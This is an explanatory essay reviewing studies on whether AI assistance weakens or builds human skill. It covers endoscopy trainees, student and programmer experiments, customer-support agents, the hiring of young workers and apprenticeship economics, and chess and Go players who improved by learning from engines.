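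*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares three endoscopists at a Polish centre who trained with AI and three who trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed independently and without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%, the opposite of what never-skilling would produce. The researchers think that checking the system's frequent false alarms may have taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

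That is possible, but the study covers only six doctors, although it includes 6,000 patients. Trainees' detection rates range from 14% to 36% in research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, so a five-percentage-point gap between two groups of three could reflect which trainees were in each group. The trainees also had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to the groups.

Training with AI could also lead to "mis-skilling", the term *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses for acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. For example, a trainee might learn to watch for the AI's marks instead of the bowel wall, and would look competent until the system missed something.

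### Opinions and measurements

Surveys of clinicians can't fill these gaps. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of 13 studies covering 1,538 people, found that about 80% were interested in using AI and 74% believed it could improve detection. These figures help predict whether doctors will adopt the technology, but not whether their skills will decline. Surveys of how many clinicians fear such a decline can't show whether it happens either, because people often don't notice their own skills slipping.

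Measuring unaided performance is more useful. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit results with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work with the system off. Clinics could do this fairly easily, since they already record detection rates and the Polish centres' equipment switched off automatically on set days. The main difficulty is getting enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%, a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and another 800 from after.

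## Students: practice with AI and performance without it

Education researchers can randomly assign students to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it, which most colonoscopy trials with trainees did not do. Some education experiments have found that students who practised with AI did worse on the test than those who practised without it, as one would expect in the early stages of never-skilling, while others have found that they did better.

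### Why practice takes effort

A student who works through an equation has to decide what to do first, recall how to do it and notice when the result looks wrong, just as they would in an exam. Reading a finished solution requires none of this, and a student who can follow every line may wrongly conclude that they could produce it themselves. Answering practice questions takes more mental effort than passive study and improves retention, according to research cited in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026).

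Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coach not crutch* that learning depends on the conditions of practice as well as on effort. Someone can work hard for an hour and learn very little if they never find out what a good answer looks like. AI may reduce students' effort while making each minute of practice more productive, so its overall effect on learning depends on which change is larger.

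### Maths practice in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. They came from about 50 classrooms and had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session they practised and then took an exam without help.

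One group of students practised without AI, a second used GPT-4 as a standard chatbot, and a third used a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Practice scores were 48% higher with the standard chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

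The 17% loss is relative to the control group's average, which was fairly low. It equals about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly 5 points on a 100-point exam. That is modest, but it came from a single practice session.

Students who used the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but learned no more. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the open chatbot was a success and the tutor a greater one. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

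The open chatbot may also have been unusually tempting. Strömberg and colleagues note that it came preloaded with the practice questions, so students could get answers with almost no effort. With an ordinary chatbot, they would have had to type or photograph each question.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three alone. The control group did all 15 alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay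 didn't depend on correct answers.

The second experiment repeated this with more people and added a pretest. It also gave the control group a sidebar that also disappeared, which showed only worked solutions they had already seen. The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three without it.

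| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in problems solved are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first is probably too large. In that experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. These rules removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because people who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment excluded people based on the pretest instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

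The evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that they do worse. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Participants had little reason to try hard in any of the experiments, and some may simply have been annoyed to lose the assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

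In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% for the control group. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who wanted answers may have been less motivated from the start. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems wouldn't be a good measure of motivation.

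In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how many points participants lost for using AI help. The 124 participants solved puzzles that required putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20 and then worked alone again. During practice, one group had no AI. The other two could have the AI reveal an object's position whenever they liked. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each reveal deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

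All three groups got faster. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group whose AI help was hard to get by 1.66, and the group whose help was easy to get by 1.32. One would expect this order if easy help reduces learning, but the difference between the first and last groups is statistically significant only by a lenient test. Accuracy in the final phase was about the same across groups. The clearest difference was in speed at the end, when people who had had easy help took 112 seconds per puzzle and those who had had none took 92.

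The comparison was also diluted because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. Among all participants, those who spent a larger share of the practice time working without help improved somewhat more, while how often they asked for help made no difference. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that independent reasoning matters more than how often people use AI. It could also be that people who are good at learning puzzles like to work on them alone.

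### People who learned more with AI

Lira and colleagues found that people can learn more with AI while doing less. In the first of their three experiments, 2,238 adults had a short lesson on professional writing. Some then practiced by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it, some practiced alone, and some didn't practice. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

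The people who had practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone, but their unaided letters were 0.38 standard deviations better. A day later, the gap was 0.41. In another experiment, people who practised with AI outperformed those who received feedback from professional editors by 0.20 standard deviations.

A language model gave these scores, judging the letters by the same five principles that the lesson taught and the AI tool applied. Human judges saw smaller differences. They preferred the letters of people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone, and they saw no difference between AI practice and the editors' feedback. Practising with AI probably did teach people something, but its advantage looks larger when the scoring uses the same principles as the tool.

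A day after the experiment, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who hadn't practised. A few minutes of rewriting had taught them almost nothing, so using AI didn't displace any useful practice. By contrast, people do get better at fractions by practising them. In the last experiment, participants who only looked at a letter revised by AI improved as much as those who practised with the tool. They were learning from a good example, which a textbook could also have provided, though not one tailored to the letter in front of them.

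*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested ordinary ChatGPT on a more typical college assignment. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right and the AI group did 7.2 percentage points better. Cheating may explain some of that gain, about a fifth by Contractor and Reyes's estimate, since students in the AI group broke the test's rules more often.

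In a second session a week later, in which nobody cheated, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (about 0.21 standard deviations), just short of statistical significance. The essays this group wrote without AI in that session were also slightly better.

Both groups spent about the same time on the assignment, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Most of those who used AI asked it only to explain things, while about 9% only had it write for them. Graders rated the first essays from this 9% 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were, if anything, slightly worse than the control group's. The 9% were probably only half a dozen students, so the result is suggestive at best.

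Contractor and Reyes use a mathematical model to explain the pattern. In the model, a student learns from both research and writing, and wants both to know the subject and to hand in a good essay. An AI tutor makes research more productive, so the student does more of it. If AI writes the essay, the student's knowledge no longer improves it, so the student has one less reason to do the research. The student then learns less even from the parts of the assignment that the AI didn't do. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which the experiment supports but can't prove.

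### What makes a tutor useful

The Turkish tutor and the open chatbot used the same underlying model and differed mainly in whether the student or the AI produced the answer. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that gave learners the same AI tool but steered some towards using it to learn. Test scores rose in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

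Students in Munich who learned Java with a purpose-built tutor gained no more knowledge than those who used unrestricted ChatGPT. At Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with AI led students of Esperanto to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Telling students to use a chatbot responsibly may be less effective than giving them one that withholds the answer.

An AI tutor that withholds answers also has to say something useful in their place. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, human tutors checked each message that an AI tutor drafted for maths students and approved the vast majority without changes. This suggests the messages were good, but the trial didn't measure longer-term effects on learning.

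Feedback is usually more useful after an attempt, because the student then has a mistake to correct. Lira and colleagues cite research in which people learned more if they tried a task before using AI than if they used AI first. But making students wait doesn't always help. In a Berlin experiment that Contractor and Reyes describe, 334 university students studied economics from a textbook. Those who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those with only the textbook. Those who got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone scored 0.13 higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the task is to understand a text, a good explanation at the start may help more than ten minutes of reading alone.

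The results also depend on how closely the test matches what students practised or saw. A finished cover letter shows the qualities that a writer should imitate, but the answer to a fraction problem is a single number, which helps little in solving the next one. Lira and colleagues make this point and doubt that their result would carry over to maths or programming.

Some tests can't detect a loss in unaided performance. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared each year's students on one course and found that assignment scores and grades stayed broadly flat as AI use grew. But students could resubmit assignments until their code worked, so these scores are little evidence of what they could do alone.

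Schools had a similar argument over calculators. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis combined 54 studies of calculators in school maths. When students used them in both lessons and tests, their computation and problem-solving improved. When the tests didn't allow calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no overall harm to students' skills. This is good evidence that a tool can take over part of a subject without harming students' grasp of the rest. Unlike calculators, which did no harm on average, the open chatbot in Turkey did. Students can also paste a whole question into a chatbot, so they don't have to work out what to calculate, as they would with a calculator.

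### A brain study and a survey

Two studies from 2025 often come up in arguments about AI and thinking, but neither shows that AI reduces people's abilities. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues split 54 participants equally into groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, Google Search or no tools. They used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing, and were less likely to be able to quote a sentence from their own essay afterwards.

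It is unsurprising that ChatGPT users remembered less of their essays and showed different brain activity, since people remember sentences better when they have composed them, and composing sentences uses the brain differently. These differences don't show that ChatGPT harmed the users' writing ability. That would require evidence that they later wrote worse without it, and as Lira and colleagues point out, the study didn't include an unaided test of writing skill. With 18 people per group, it was also unlikely to detect any but a very large difference.

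Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on measures of critical thinking. AI use might have caused this, but people who don't enjoy thinking hard may also be more likely to use AI, and age or education could affect both AI use and critical thinking. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations or show that anyone's thinking has got worse. Neither study provides much evidence about whether AI affects basic cognitive capacities as well as learned skills.

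### Months and years

The experiments in Turkey and those by Liu and colleagues measured harm only within the same session, so they can't show whether it lasted until the next day. Researchers have tracked the gains for slightly longer, with follow-ups after a day for the cover letters and a week for the college assignment. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework suffered a lasting loss.

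Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 randomised trials that compared students who had used AI with a control group who had not, and tested both groups without AI. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). However, many of these trials used special tutors or supervised lessons. In one of the longer trials, 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone either used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly maths lessons or carried on as normal. After eight weeks, the classes with AI were ahead by 0.26 standard deviations.

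Students doing homework on their own may behave very differently. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things around on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The relative fall was 31% in high schools and 9% in middle schools, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

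On placement tests, the same decline appeared when students were unsupervised and disappeared when they were supervised. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* notes that the researchers couldn't see what else was on students' screens. Still, it is hard to explain this pattern except by AI use.

The evidence that students learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. For a student who previously had an 80% chance of answering correctly, that would lower the chance to 75%. A general decline in reading could also explain this drop, though it wouldn't explain why students rushed word problems only when unsupervised.

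Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, using their exam and homework records. In June 2025, the researchers asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then. The researchers compared changes in scores after students started using AI with changes among students who never did.

Within six months, the AI users' homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Their scores on high school and university entrance exams fell by 24% and 18% respectively, though these declines took about two years to reach their full size. If this is right, experiments that last an afternoon will not detect most of the harm.

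The losses were concentrated in the 81% of AI users who seemed to be outsourcing their homework, finishing it faster than even the quickest students without AI and still getting high marks. Exam results were about the same for students without AI and AI users who spent as long on their homework. That fits the experiments, in which people who asked for explanations or hints generally did better than people who asked for answers.

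But the size of the effect is hard to believe. A 20% fall in the monthly exam average is 1.4 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of students' scores, and that the figure would be about half as large measured against the spread in a single subject. Even a fall of 0.7 standard deviations would move an average student down to about the 24th percentile, and is more than three times the loss in Turkey. The students also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school, in which case their scores would have fallen anyway.

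The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank over time, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. Students or teachers may have been adapting. The study counts students as AI users from the month they start, so it can't show whether those who stop using AI catch up. Catching up may get harder the longer they wait, because later material in school subjects builds on earlier material. A student who never learned fractions will struggle with algebra, even if they do all the algebra homework themselves.

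## Programmers and other beginners: how experts are produced

Schools and universities teach the basics of most professions, but people usually become experts at work. A junior lawyer checks contracts for a partner, and a new programmer fixes small bugs in code that senior colleagues wrote. The employer gets some useful work, and the beginner sees how the harder work is done. AI can now do many of these simple tasks, so beginners may learn less from the ones they still do, and firms may hire fewer beginners.

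### Learning beside experts

In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that humans diverged from the other great apes because they gradually came to enrich the learning environment of the next generation. A child among toolmakers grows up with adults at work, tools to try and materials at every stage of preparation. The adults needn't intend this as teaching. They hand over the easier jobs to save themselves work, and those jobs are also good practice for a beginner. This is niche construction, since the adults' ordinary work creates the setting in which the young become skilled.

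If Sterelny is right, a community can lose skills without anyone becoming less intelligent. In the online discussion of a 2010 essay, also called *The Evolved Apprentice*, Sterelny says that keeping and expanding a body of skill depends on how people organise the learning environment as well as on their minds. The archaeological record should therefore show partial reversals in skill, and Sterelny thinks it does.

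The theory is mainly about human evolution, and applying it to modern offices is a stretch. When a critic suggested extending it to contemporary questions about knowledge, Sterelny wondered in *The Evolved Apprentice Model* whether that would make it too general to explain much. But economists describe modern professions in similar terms. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) deals with tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts can't fully put into words. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that such an art can be passed on "only by example from master to apprentice".

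Beginners usually can't afford an expert's time. Banks are reluctant to lend against know-how because they can't repossess it, and employers hesitate to pay for general training because a rival could hire the trainee afterwards. Beginners therefore work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If software can do the review for a few dollars, the associate's work no longer covers the cost of the training.

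### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less on the job when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

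The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, so they had more practice at fixing them.

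The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
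| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12 averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. This fits the school experiments, in which students who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who asked for answers. But the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, and the more curious ones may have learned more in any case. The 86% comes from two people.

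Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks. They received a flat fee and instructions to work fast, so they had little reason to remember Trio. A programmer who needed it for a job might go back and learn it properly. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which can write and run code with little human input. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

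They also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In the first two pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

### Customer support when the AI goes down

Beginners in customer support seem to have learned something from AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of support agents who received AI-suggested replies during customer chats. The suggestions helped agents solve about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, and the most skilled fifth gained nothing.

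After two months, new agents with the AI were solving 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. They might have been learning faster or only copying good suggestions. Software outages, which cut off the suggestions, offered a way to tell. During outages, agents who had been using the AI still solved problems faster than before they had it. This gain was larger for agents who had used the AI longer and for those who had followed its advice more closely.

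This is good evidence that people can learn from AI at work, although it is weaker than a randomised test. Managers decided when most agents got the AI, and agents who followed its advice closely may have been keener to learn.

The support agents probably learned more than many of the programmers because they handled similar problems day after day and had to decide whether each suggestion suited the customer. They followed only about 38% of the suggestions. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution once gets neither the repetition nor the practice in judging. Shen and Tamkin also cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants who used AI for data-science tasks beyond their training and lost the extra ability when they no longer had the AI.

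The AI may have helped new agents by passing on what the best agents did. It can show everyone at once how an expert handles a complaint, while an expert can sit beside only a few beginners. But the AI still learns from the best agents' conversations, and their work got slightly worse on some measures of quality after it arrived. If they start accepting its suggestions instead of working out their own answers, it will have less to learn from.

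### Fewer jobs for beginners

Beginners can't learn at work if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

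Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment held up. Firms hired fewer young people but were no more likely than before to lose the ones they already employed. Young workers' employment declined mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not show the same decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Some economists blame interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the estimate is almost unchanged when adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

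Remote work is another possible explanation, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Controlling for it reduces the estimated fall in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, only from 18 to 15 percentage points. However, Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more of the pattern.

The most serious objection is that graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, to 9 points. But AI is good at much of what universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

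The payroll data may also exaggerate the national trend. For 2022 to 2024, they show a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations, while a large government survey shows a 2-point gap that could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Young people are therefore likely finding it harder to get into white-collar work, and AI is probably one reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as an early warning, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

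A young person who can't find a first job misses the training whether the cause is AI or interest rates. The cause matters for the supply of experts mainly because it affects how long the slump will last. Interest rates go up and down, but AI is likely to keep getting better at beginners' tasks.

### Keeping the job but losing the practice

Even beginners who have a job can lose the practice it used to give them. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) describes how this happened in surgery, drawing on two years of observing surgical training at five sites and interviews with surgeons and trainees at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, trainees learned by gradually doing more of each operation. In robotic surgery, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console and needs much less help from a trainee. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty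 times less practice".

The robot let one expert do work that had previously taken two people, but it was not an AI system and did not operate on its own. The experts kept their skills and the hospitals kept their trainees, so the problem would have been hard to detect early from surgical results or employment figures. It was not a niche problem, since American surgeons did more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012.

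Beginners may also learn from worse teachers. In Ide's mathematical model, there are as many beginners as experts, and each beginner eventually becomes exactly as good as the expert they work for. If each working expert needs four beginners, only the best quarter of experts get any, so the whole next generation learns from them.

Now suppose software takes over half of the beginners' tasks, so that each expert needs only two beginners instead of four. The best half of experts can now work. Output rises and every beginner still has a job, but half of them learn from experts who previously wouldn't have trained anyone. The next generation is less skilled than it would have been, and growth slows. This wouldn't happen if the software also let the best experts take on twice as many projects, since they would still need four beginners each. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the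 first case better than the second, but nobody has tracked which experts the displaced beginners end up working for.

### A shortage that arrives ten years late

Suppose a profession hires 1,000 beginners a year. They take ten years to become experts, then work for another 25, and nobody leaves early. The profession has 25,000 experts, with 1,000 qualifying and 1,000 retiring each year. Firms then discover that AI can do half of the beginners' work, so they cut hiring to 500 a year.

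For the next ten years, the number of experts doesn't change, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time was already in training. Firms save money on salaries and see no harm. From year 10, only 500 people qualify each year while 1,000 retire. Suppose that firms notice the decline in year 15 and immediately go back to hiring 1,000:

| Years since the cut | Beginners hired per year | New experts per year | Experts |
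|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 500 from now on | 25,000 |
| 15 | back to 1,000 | 500 | 22,500 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 from now on | 17,500 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,500 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 |

When firms reverse the cut, they have lost only a tenth of their experts. The number of experts keeps falling for another ten years because the new recruits are still learning, and it doesn't fully recover until year 50.

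These numbers are only an illustration. Halving recruitment is a much larger change than anything in the payroll data, and firms could hire more than 1,000 beginners a year to catch up. There would also be no shortage if AI let 17,500 experts do the work of 25,000. But firms have to decide how many beginners to hire now by guessing how good AI will be in ten years. If they overestimate it, they can't quickly correct the mistake. Ide cites a model by Friebel and colleagues in which AI leads to hiring freezes followed by swings in employment.

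### Other ways in

Beginners may find other ways to learn. Surgical residents at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, now practice at a surgical robot's console, where mistakes don't hurt anyone. Previously, they trained mainly in assisting at the bedside. One resident said the sessions showed which techniques needed work. Console practice can't reproduce everything that happens in an operation, but it restores some of the time at the controls that trainees lost with robotic surgery.

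AI tutors could help too. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a learning environment built around AI agents, with tasks that included preparing for the bar exam for lawyers. People who used it learned 0.56 standard deviations more in the session (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05) than those who used an ordinary AI assistant. Its advantage over a chatbot set up to act as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, and could have been due to chance. The experiment compared kinds of AI with each other, so it can't show whether any of them could replace a year of working beside a good lawyer.

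Polanyi argued that experts can't write down everything they know, but AI tutors can still learn from examples of experts' work, as the customer-support software did. Support agents do nearly all of their work in text, which made this easier. A senior lawyer's decision not to raise a point in a negotiation leaves much less for AI to learn from.

Firms might also still find it worthwhile to train people. AI reduces what a beginner's work is worth, but can increase what the firm earns from someone who is partly trained. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, described this to Kellogg Insight (2026) as "a race between the two". In the model from *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), an apprenticeship stays at least as profitable as before AI if a trained person using AI produces more than about 2.7 times as much value as AI does alone. Below that ratio, training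 gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships.

The threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but the ratio will fall if AI working alone improves faster than experts working with it. Professions might then have to pay for training directly. A firm has little reason to do this if its rivals can hire the people it trains, unless the law requires all firms to provide training, as in aviation.

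## Chess and Go players: people who improved after machines surpassed them

Chess and Go offer the best evidence that people can become more skilled by learning from machines that beat them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. People stayed ahead in Go until March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Other very strong Go programs followed in 2017. Ordinary tournaments in both games ban computer help, so their records show what players can do unaided.

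### Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scores 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The scores are based on KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. For each position, KataGo chose its best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's move. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional's move scores 97.

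Move quality changed fairly little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. The analysis allowed for differences between players, so the rise doesn't just reflect better players entering the profession. The average move improved by at least 0.6 points. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. If two players were equal and only one of them improved by 0.6 points on each of those 30 moves, that player's chance of winning would rise, very roughly, from 50% to 68%.

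Shin and colleagues also measured each game's novelty by how early it produced a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game in the database. Novelty tends to fall over time because the database keeps growing, but it jumped after AlphaGo. The new moves were also better. Before AlphaGo, a move that broke with all earlier games scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, it scored only 0.1 points lower.

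There was no comparison group of professionals without AI, so something else could have caused the improvement. But it is hard to think what else would have ended such a long plateau at that moment. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), also found that players' decisions seemed to improve when they could observe the AI's reasoning.

### Did players just memorise the machine's moves?

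Shin and colleagues tested whether players had memorised a program's openings without understanding them. Move quality rose even among the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21, and for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the line KataGo recommended.

To test whether professionals had copied their new moves from AI, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival. If professionals had been copying such games, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

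These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorising, but players may still have memorised fragments. Go players learn standard sequences for a corner of the board, and one of these can appear in a game whose overall position is new. Someone could also play a move that differs from KataGo's because they had memorised another program's top move. But a player still has to judge which fragment suits the rest of the board, which is a large part of being good at Go.

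There is some evidence from beyond the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using KataGo to estimate how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on each other. When this "tension" is high, a single move can affect several fights at once. Professionals have sustained more tension since 2016, which brings their play closer to that of strong programs. General improvement wouldn't explain this, because stronger players' games usually have less tension than weaker players' games.

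However, the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AI probably doesn't explain all of it. More complicated positions also aren't necessarily better. Cerioli and colleagues found that people still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

According to *Computers and chess masters* (2024), the best chess players' decisions mostly improved steadily over four decades, roughly in step with the machines, rather than jumping as Go players' did. Only the youngest top players made marked gains, in the late 1990s, and the newest engines (chess-playing programs) had not noticeably changed the best players' results. Chess may have differed from Go because its players had been learning from strong engines for years, whereas Go players suddenly had a lot to learn.

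### Chess computers as training partners

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) separates the effect of computers from other changes in chess by comparing how players' performance changed in Western Europe and the Soviet Union. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unobtainable in the Soviet Union until 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. Anything affecting chess everywhere, such as new opening theory, would cancel out in the comparison. The data covered more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

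Before 1977, players in the two regions were developing similarly. Western players then pulled ahead while only they had computers, and the difference disappeared after 1989. On average, access to computers added about 11 points to a player's Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A player who gains 11 points can expect to score about 51.6% against an opponent who used to be their equal. The gain is small, but it is averaged over all Western players in the data, including those who never used a chess computer.

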